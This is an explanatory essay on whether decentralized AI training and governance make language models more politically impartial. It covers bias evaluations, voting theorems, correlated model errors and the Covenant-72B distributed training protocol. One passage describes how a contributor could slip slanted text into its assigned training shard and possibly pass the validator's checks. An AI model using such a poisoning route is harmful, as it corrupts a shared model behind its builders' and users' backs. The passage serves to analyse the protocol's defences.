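# Does decentralized training or governance make AI models more impartial?

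## Impartiality, and what can be decentralized in an AI model

Decentralized AI covers methods for building or governing AI models without leaving the whole job to one organization. It includes federated learning, in which hospitals or phone owners keep their data and send only updates to a shared model; training runs that link computers in many places over the internet; open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify; and blockchain networks, whose members vote on rules or earn tokens for their work. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep synchronized without a central record-keeper. Advocates of these methods usually argue for them on grounds of privacy, cost or competition. Many add that a model outside any single company's control will be more neutral.

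Whether decentralization makes a model more impartial depends a good deal on what the company developing it controlled beforehand. A model's leanings form at several stages between the raw text and the finished product, and different people can control each one.

### How a language model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a huge set of numbers (its weights) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text, run it through the model in batches, and adjust the weights after each batch to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers don't specify what the model should say about taxes or immigration at this stage, but they do choose which websites and languages to include and what to filter out. A view that appears frequently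 in the text affects the weights more than one that appears rarely.

A pretrained model continues text but is not yet good at answering questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of requests paired with good answers. The people who write those answers decide whether the model responds to a question about abortion with an essay, a refusal or a summary of both sides.

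The next stage is preference feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices. This reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) also describes a shorter method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. In both methods, the developer picks the raters and decides how much each judgement counts. Written principles can replace some of the raters' judgements. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training that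 rewards the model for answers closer to traits the company wrote down, including that nobody should be able to tell whether the model is conservative or liberal.

At the last stage, release, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. If it keeps them, it continues to shape answers after training through a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before every conversation) and features such as memory of a user's earlier chats.

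### Five things to spread, and who still decides

Each stage depends on something that a project could spread among many people.

| What is spread | What the many people do | What one party can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Lend machines for the arithmetic of training | The data, the training goal, the finished product |
| Data | Keep their own data and send updates, or sell access | Who may join, the training goal, how to combine the updates |
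| Ratings | Compare the model's answers | Which questions and answers raters see, how to weigh their choices |
| Copies of the weights | Download, run and modify the model | Everything that went into the original version |
| Authority over rules | Vote or deliberate on what the model should do | Who counts as a member, what goes on the ballot |

A project can decentralize any one of these and keep the other four centralized. For example, people who lend their computers to train a model on a dataset that one firm assembled have little or no say over the model's slant, meaning any consistent lean towards one side of a contested question.

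Researchers who favour decentralization make similar distinctions. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues distinguish between decentralized data, computation and coordination. They consider federated learning only partly decentralized because it spreads the data but normally keeps a central orchestrator, which "concentrates control of access and distribution in a few entities." The coordinator is whoever fills that central role, whether a person, a team or a software protocol. Contributors are the people who supply computation, data, ratings or votes.

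Some of the five are also much harder to decentralize than others. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), which draws on thirty-six interviews, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center found that chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist in all other areas.

### Fair procedures and impartial answers

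In this debate, "neutral" can mean two things. A model is impartial if its outputs treat people, groups and contested viewpoints even-handedly. Rules are procedurally neutral if they favour no participant or option in advance, whatever outcome they produce.

Blockchain designers have mostly cared about making rules impartial. Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the best-known statement of this ideal in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*. He defines a mechanism as a procedure that turns many people's inputs into a decision, such as an auction, an election or upvoting. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. Paying a fixed reward to whoever adds a block to the chain meets this standard, but paying Bob a thousand coins because he has written a lot of good code does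 not, even if he deserves them. Buterin gives designers four rules: write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, make the code and its execution public, keep it simple, and don't change it too often.

He acknowledges that neutrality "is never total", since even a fixed block reward favours people with cheap electricity, and that a mechanism can be "both credibly neutral and terrible". Under his first rule, he argues, most of the information in the result should come from the participants and little from the designer. This matters a great deal for AI, because a mechanism built that way will pass on the participants' biases.

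The mathematician Kenneth May had given much the same idea a precise form in 1952, for votes between two options. He set four conditions for a voting rule. It must return a result, possibly a tie, for every set of ballots. It must be anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. It must be neutral, meaning that the result switches if every voter switches sides. Finally, if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option must win outright. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

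Suppose 100 people rate a model's answers on 50 contested political questions. Sixty of them lean toward one side and forty toward the other, and on each question they choose between an answer that argues for the first side and one that argues for the second. If everyone votes with their own side, the first side wins 60 to 40 on all 50 questions. A model trained to imitate the winning answers will then take the first side every time, even though the vote treated all raters and both sides equally. Real preference training is more complicated than a majority vote, so the resulting model may be less one-sided.

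Adding a two-sided summary to the ballot may not help, because it also loses 60 to 40 if the sixty prefer their own side's case. That preference is plausible, since *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views.

Conversely, a single company can, without consulting anyone, instruct its model to present both sides' cases with equal care. If the training succeeds, the model's answers will be more impartial than the ones the 100 raters voted for. Political philosophers have long separated impartial procedures from impartial results. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that no institution could have all three, and thought neutrality of effect impossible.

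### How researchers measure impartiality

The AI companies' own tests mostly compare how a model treats opposing sides. For its 2025 evaluation, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one issue from opposite political sides, for instance by requesting a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

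Anthropic produced these scores for its own model and its rivals' with Claude as the main grader, so the choice of grader matters. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on 92% of individual pairs, which is better than the 85% agreement Anthropic saw among human graders in a similar exercise. The two graders' overall results differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces this gap to pairs that GPT-5 sometimes rated as even-handed even though one answer, while polite and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on what the grader counts as even-handed. The setup also differed, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them.

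OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. An AI model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst older model scored 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, charged conservative questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more still.

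Both evaluations focus on American politics, and Anthropic's covers only single answers to single requests. Other researchers have since tested conditions that these two left out, and their results are less reassuring.

Impartiality can also be tested with plain political questions, where the user doesn't ask for help arguing a side. In June 2026 the Washington Post put such questions to several chatbots and classified the arguments in their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides' arguments 57% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the left-only share was 80%, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, which also notes that the Post limited answers to 30 words. That limit leaves little room for a second side, though Gemini 3.1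 Pro included both more than 90% of the time. These results are consistent with Anthropic's high scores, because a model can help a Democrat and a Republican equally well when each asks for an essay and still lean when someone just asks a question.

The language of a prompt also affects what a model presents as neutral. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) had 11 models write the case for, the case against and a neutral passage on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the other two. Prompt language explained 62% of the systematic variation in that position, while all effects involving the choice of model explained only 12%. But systematic variation was a small share of the total. About 88% of all variation came from how the researchers worded the request, so a single answer is a poor guide to a model's slant.

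Most tests also use new accounts, which lack the history that real users have. In the field audit from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a test without personalization would have missed it.

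Newer paired tests measure subtler differences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores tone and practical helpfulness separately for pairs such as Obama and Reagan. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflict scenarios. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8% of pairs.

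A second group of measures compares models with the public. OpinionQA, described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compares a model's answers with opinion polls to show whose views they resemble. The answers barely reflect some groups' views. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Swedish political parties. It reports that about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 issues favoured no parliamentary party, with Grok the only clear outlier. Such comparisons show whether a model is representative, which is different from being even-handed. If the public were split 60–40 on an issue, a model that expressed each view in those proportions would match the polls exactly but argue for the majority more often.

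Another weakness of questionnaires is that the format can change the results. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass, a popular quiz that places people on two axes, under 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Most models came out left-libertarian on average, but their placements moved substantially with the format. Political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users instead, and found that people overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

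The third measure, the fairness gap, comes from systems that make predictions about people. It is the difference between demographic groups in how often the system decides in their favour, or in how often it errs. Suppose a model approves 50% of loan applicants from one group and 30% from another. The approval gap is 20 percentage points, but if exactly those people would have repaid, the model has made no mistakes and the error gap is zero. A researcher therefore has to say which gap counts. Neither gap measures how a model treats political viewpoints, and an essay on gun control has no correct answer to check against, so a narrower fairness gap in a lending model is not evidence of political impartiality.

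### Neutrality by degrees

These measures disagree so much that there may be nothing definite to measure. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality, in the sense of favouring no viewpoint over another, is impossible. A moderate position is still a position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can judge neutrality by tracing all of an answer's effects or by observing the intentions behind it. Training text and human raters also have political leanings, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer in a particular case.

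Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refuse, sidestep the question, present all reasonable views, or take a view and label it as one. Three apply to a whole system: treat all users alike, mirror each user's outlook, or publish the system's known biases. The eighth applies to all AI systems together and relies on users having many models with different leanings to choose from. Each method has a drawback. Refusal is safe but useless, for example, and presenting all reasonable views requires deciding which views are reasonable. The methods also conflict. ChatGPT's drift towards its users' own parties would break the rule of treating all users alike but satisfy the rule of mirroring them.

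Fisher and colleagues' test of four models offers an early hint about how openness relates to impartiality. On political-opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. Of the two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without flagging it in 8.1% of answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. Fisher and colleagues suggest that extra filters at the closed companies may explain the difference.

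The impossibility argument is persuasive against promises of a perfectly neutral model, but less persuasive against comparisons between two models. A paired test does not need an agreed political centre because it measures only whether a model treats one side as it treats the other, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a pair.

### Three versions of the claim

Advocates give at least three different reasons for thinking that decentralization makes models more impartial, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

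Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, that centralization can narrow the range of views in AI outputs because "controlling entities may impose their biases". Three of the eight authors work at FLock.io, whose training network is among the projects they survey. On this view, nobody could impose their biases if there were no single controller. The danger is real enough. Elon Musk has said he wants Grok closer to his own political views, and the researchers at Chalmers University of Technology found Grok well away from the other models on migration, crime and gender. But a good deal of slant arises without anyone imposing it. The social network Gab built its model, Arya, on what it calls conservative principles, but failed to get the slant it wanted. In a Washington Post test reported by The Decoder, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as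 often as right-leaning ones. At best, then, this argument for decentralization applies to deliberate slant, and only where authority over the rules is decentralized.

Others hope that a variety of contributors will make a model more impartial because their biases should offset one another. Jiang and colleagues argue that today's preference data over-represent English-speaking, Western and high-income people. They say that a federated form of preference training could let a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh take part without giving up its data, and that the shared model would be better calibrated because it covered more of humanity. Broader coverage would make a model more representative, but it would make the model more impartial only if the contributors' leanings point in different directions, since averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. Amayuelas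 and colleagues tested 11 models from nine developers in five countries, and a grader found 14.5% of their paired answers uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The tilt ran the same way in all 11 models, which gives some reason to doubt that varied contributors' biases would offset one another. This evidence is indirect, because separate companies are not contributors to one model.

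In the remaining version, openness makes a model more impartial because outsiders who can inspect its history can find its biases and get them corrected. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) proposes recording data updates, retraining and code changes on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly alter them, so that regulators and others can monitor a system's biases. All three authors worked at Algovera, a group that funds AI projects through blockchain voting and that paid for the paper. Such a log would show when someone retrained the model but not which way the new version leans, so someone would still have to test it, and then someone with authority over the model, or with their own copy, would have to act on the result.

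Clifton and colleagues would give that authority to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. They acknowledge that one person can hold many anonymous accounts and outvote everybody else (a Sybil attack). They also note that the voters may not be very diverse, citing an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79% were men between 20 and 40.

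## When averaging many contributors cancels bias

The hope that varied contributors' biases will offset one another rests on arithmetic that works only under certain conditions. Suppose each contributor's lean on a contested question is a number, where zero is even-handed, positive numbers favour one side and negative numbers favour the other. That lean has two parts. The shared part, *c*, is the average lean of the population the contributors come from. The individual part, *e*, is whatever sets one contributor apart from that average, so across the whole population it averages zero. Contributor *i* then has the bias

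bᵢ = c + eᵢ

and the average over *n* contributors is

b̄ = c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The average of *n* copies of the shared part, *c*, is *c*, however large *n* is. The individual parts partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. If they are independent, each with standard deviation σ, their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so their average has standard deviation σ/√n.

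If c = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, a single contributor's bias has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.4. Almost one contributor in four then leans the opposite way from the mean, assuming the individual parts follow a bell curve. With 100 contributors, the spread of the average falls to 0.04 but its mean is still 0.3, so the average leans the same way as the mean practically every time. Averaging reduces the typical distance from zero (the root mean square) from 0.50 to 0.30, but adding more contributors from the same population can't bring it below 0.3.

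If all contributors share the same *c*, recruiting from a population that leans the other way helps, but giving some of the existing contributors more weight than others doesn't. For example, if fifty contributors had an average lean of +0.3 and fifty had an average of −0.3, their leans would cancel out.

The individual parts may not be independent either, for instance if many contributors read the same forum. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

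Var(b̄) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 contributors has a spread of 0.18, compared with 0.04 if they were independent. The same formula gives an effective number of contributors, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits to work by Boland and Ladha around 1990. Here the 100 contributors are worth about five independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is exactly five. A shared lean that changes from topic to topic also appears as correlation, so measuring correlations between models is one way to look for it.

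Training does not literally average opinions, and a model's slant may differ from the mean of its contributors' slants. Still, averaging cannot cancel a slant that all the contributors share.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is about whether the majority gets the right answer, while May's theorem is about whether majority rule treats voters and options equally. Condorcet's theorem assumes that there are two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

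If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 61, with a standard deviation of about five. A majority takes 51 votes, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. By the same calculation, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

The independence condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that voters who never speak to one another can still share evidence. Their example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Every juror sees the same footage, so adding jurors only makes them more likely to convict him.

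Now suppose that two-thirds of the questions are straightforward, and each of the 101 voters gets those right 80% of the time. On the remaining third, the common evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the correlation between any two voters is one third. The majority gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 67% of the time instead of 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the theorem for cases like this, in which larger groups do better but their reliability levels off below certainty.

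The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer, and some critics say political choices have none because they depend on values. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends on how the question is worded. "Which answer treats both sides fairly?" may have a correct reply even though "Which answer do you prefer?" does not. Even then, raters have to recognise the fair answer more often than not. Raters who favour their own side's case could easily do so less than half the time, and a bigger panel would then make the majority more likely to be wrong.

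### How alike separately built models are

Competing AI companies offer a rough test of independence, since nobody coordinates their models' opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, and 60% of the time on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

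Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The chance baseline is too low, though, because question-writers include wrong answers that look right, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked at random. Some of them may have been weak candidates, but an applicant whom one model undervalued couldn't count on another firm's model to make up for it.

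*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how such similarity affects a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, slightly higher than in the worked example above. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, while the effective number for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent voting would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote matched the human majority 72.0% of the time and the best single model did so 71.8% of the time, while a majority of independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

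In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3% of answers correct against 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed correct answers that some models had given.

All these tasks have answer keys. The best-known study of requests without them is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 100 open-ended requests from real conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Some wording matched exactly, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began product descriptions with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

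Those percentages exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference figure of 10% to 20% for answers to unrelated requests, which would differ greatly whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and these scored about 70% for similarity. The original pairs still passed an 80% threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so there was some convergence. But neither team had a reliable sample of human answers for comparison, and those may converge too, since people also often describe time as a river.

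Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. Asked to name a tree, the models said oak 95% of the time, while 31% of people in existing survey data gave oak first. Across 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The human answers came mostly from American students around 2004, who were probably less varied than the general public, so the real difference may be larger. The models also rarely gave some answers that a fair number of people give. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but made up only 3 of 828 model answers. Pooling more models would therefore do little to bring back less common answers.

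The same thing happens in political writing. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the prompt's language affects where a model's neutral text falls between its own arguments for and against. To check whether their 11 models shift in similar ways when the language changes, they predicted each model's pattern of shifts from the average of the other ten. The predicted and actual patterns correlated at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after a correction for noise.

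Language affected that position much more than the choice of model did, so averaging the 11 models would preserve most of the shift. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the pattern may come from the translator's choice of words. Swapping one neutral phrase for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral text by 0.163 units on the study's scale, which is well below the 0.284 for changing the language but still too large to ignore.

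### Why the models converge

Most companies keep their training data secret, so nobody can be certain where the likeness comes from. The most likely source is web text, since all the large developers draw on much the same public internet. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this explanation on a Llama model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They fine-tuned it to answer requests using about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned their five test topics. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, 48% of its answers still called time a river. The sandwich comparison began to appear occasionally only after they included five to seven copies of the example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences already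 formed in pretraining.

Parikh's results support the same conclusion. When he gave models that had not yet been fine-tuned a short list of candidate answers, they ranked the other models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Word frequency can't fully explain this, because the favourite was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass one model's tendencies on to the next. "Serendipity" may be an example. It made up 46% of the 105 models' answers to "Pick a word", yet a version of OLMo, a model with public training data, never gave it in 199 tries before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found that the fine-tuning data included an artificial random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other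 word. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, so this suggests but doesn't prove that the data caused the change.

Similar human ratings are a third possible cause, though there is less evidence for it. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, 25 people rated each answer, and reward models matched the human ratings less closely where people disagreed or liked several answers about equally. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers highest will push a language model towards that answer. But Parikh and Fortier et al. both found that preference training changed the open models they examined only slightly, and that most of the change came from the fine-tuning before it.

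Later training can also make a model less typical. In Parikh's census, the newer of two DeepSeek models with the same pretrained base gave answers that were about three times rarer among other models than the older one's. About two-thirds of that gap disappeared when he asked the models for their single most probable answer, so most of the added variety came from looser sampling and less from different preferences.

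These causes also affect decentralized projects, because training runs spread over the internet often use the same public datasets, and many independently published models are modified copies of a few open-weight models.

### Shared bias or shared truth

Models may agree because they share a bias or because the evidence favours one answer. To detect shared bias, researchers have to account for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

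Kim and colleagues do this by counting only wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead subtract the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If they match on 91% instead, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, for a score of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer a model chose and how confident it was. They find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither method can detect a faulty answer key, which would make several correct models look as if they had made the same mistake.

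Forecasts avoid that problem because they can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, since all forecasters miss together when something unlikely happens. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, more than Claude's alone. These are older models. Spiro estimates that the outcomes of about a quarter of the questions may have been in their training data, but leaving those questions out hardly changed the correlation.

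When a question has no correct answer, correctness can't explain why models agree on one. Oak is no more correct than maple, so the models' near-unanimity must come from how developers built them. That doesn't make the agreement unfair to anyone, but it means that agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

Contested political questions are harder, because they mix facts with values and no later event settles them. Researchers can still test for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the language, and checking whether the answer changes. If a neutral passage about immigration is closer to one side in Thai than in English, the facts about immigration probably aren't the reason. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that some variation is legitimate, since a text on public transport may reasonably mention different institutions in Portuguese and in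 Chinese. They also found that when a grader judged a pair of arguments uneven, it favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, which is harder to defend. Even on climate change, the science doesn't justify this imbalance, because the models were arguing about environmental policies and science can't settle who should pay for them.

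## Training one model on many people's computers

Developers normally pretrain a large model in a data centre, where thousands of processors sit close together and exchange results after every training step. Distributed pretraining uses machines in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those connections are far too slow for such frequent exchanges, so the machines train for longer between exchanges and send much less data each time.

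Advocates often call training a model on many people's computers democratic. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) presents it as a more democratic way to train language models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that their training run shows "fully democratized" participation is feasible. In both papers, democracy means that more people can supply computation. Whether this makes a model more impartial depends on what those people can change about it.

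### One training round, step by step

The company Covenant AI built Covenant-72B with two researchers from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and published a report on it in March 2026. The model has about 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Contributors could join without approval through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its members in cryptocurrency for AI work. In the report, Lidin and colleagues describe the training run as the largest of its kind to date.

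Before training, the team converted the text into tokens, cut it into pieces called shards and put them in online storage. The protocol assigned some shards to each peer, meaning each contributor's machine or group of machines. Training then went in rounds. All peers started a round with identical weights, θ, and each trained its own copy for 30 steps on its assigned text, which took about 20 minutes. Peer *r* ended up with slightly different weights, θᵣ, and calculated the difference:

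Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

This is a list of 72 billion numbers, so the peer compressed it. It divided the list into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block (ignoring plus and minus signs) and rounded those heavily. A full block takes up 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number. The compressed block needs 2 bits for each kept value and 12 to record its position, or 896 bits in all, which is about 146 times smaller. The peer saved whatever it had left out, eᵣ, and added 95% of it to the next round's difference, so that small but persistent changes would eventually get through. If C stands for compression, the peer sent

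uᵣ = C(Δᵣ + 0.95eᵣ)

A program called a validator then scored the updates and selected up to 20 of them. The protocol adjusted their sizes so that no peer could dominate with an abnormally large update, and every peer downloaded the selected updates and applied their average:

θ_new = θ − α × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_R) / R

Here *R* is the number of selected updates. The step size α was 1 for most of the run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 near the end. Ignoring compression, suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and two peers move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences from the starting weight are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so with α = 1 the new shared weight is 0.46, halfway between the two peers' values.

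Lidin and colleagues call this method SparseLoCo. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round, so the processors spent roughly 94.5% of their time on training. This is impressive engineering, since an earlier internet run with a much smaller model needed more than eight minutes per exchange.

### Why contributors' opinions stay out of the model

A network that pays strangers for updates attracts people who want to be paid without doing the work. They could send random numbers or copy another peer's update. Covenant AI guards against this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. The validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies one peer's update and measures again. The more the prediction improves, the higher the peer's score. Testing every peer in every round would take too long, so the validator tests only some of them each time and keeps a running ranking.

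Gauntlet also checks whether peers trained on the text they were assigned. The validator tests each update on some of the peer's assigned text and on randomly chosen text from elsewhere in the dataset. If the peer trained on its assigned text, the update should improve the model more on that text than on the random text. A peer whose update does the reverse gets a negative score.

A contributor who dislikes the team's choice of web pages might train on trade union newsletters instead. The resulting update would have no special connection to the assigned shard, so the contributor would risk a negative score and might lose both the payment and any effect on the model. Two contributors with opposite politics who receive the same shard and follow the rules will send nearly the same update. The protocol is designed to make contributors interchangeable so that the team can use computers whose owners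 it has no reason to trust.

In the formula for averaging contributors' biases, bᵢ = c + eᵢ, the shared part, *c*, is here the lean of the dataset. The individual part, *eᵢ*, reflects which slice of that dataset a peer happened to receive and has nothing to do with the peer's owner. Averaging more peers therefore brings the model closer to the lean of the whole dataset. The scoring rule also pushes the model toward that lean. An update that made the model more even-handed about abortion but slightly worse at predicting the chosen web pages would score lower than one that did the opposite.

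A peer might pass this check even if it mixed some slanted text into its assigned shard, because its update could still improve the model most on the assigned text. With 20 updates in the average, that peer would have about a twentieth of the weight in any round that included its update. But this would be sabotage. A project that wanted contributors' outlooks to shape the model would have to let them choose text openly, as federated learning does when participants train on their own private data.

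Gauntlet comes close to procedural neutrality because it scores each peer by the effect of its update, regardless of who owns the machine. This is fair to the people who want to earn tokens, but it doesn't remove any slant the model learns from its training text.

### Who decided what

The team took nearly all the training text from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. For the last 14.2 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total, it switched to a mixture of instructions, artificial web text, code, mathematics and ordinary web pages. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Whoever picks even a small part of the data can therefore visibly affect the model. MMLU measures knowledge, so this result doesn't show how much the choice of data changed the model's slant.

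The team then fine-tuned the model for conversation on another 14.8 billion tokens. It did this offline, so the network's contributors had no part in one of the stages that matter most for impartiality. The team also chose the model's design and how quickly it learned.

Contributors could join or leave when they chose. When fewer took part than expected, the team delayed a planned slowdown in learning so that the model could still train on all the planned text. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them counted. At least 70 contributed over the whole run. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are made for data centres, so most contributors were not using ordinary personal computers.

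### Pluralis-8B and the other internet runs

Pluralis Research set much lower requirements for contributors' machines when it trained Pluralis-8B between May 14 and June 23, 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 outside machines took part, 55% of them with one of two gaming graphics cards. Each machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a fast, responsive internet connection. But half of the machines had about 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory or more. Few home computers have that much, which suggests that many contributors used professional or rented equipment.

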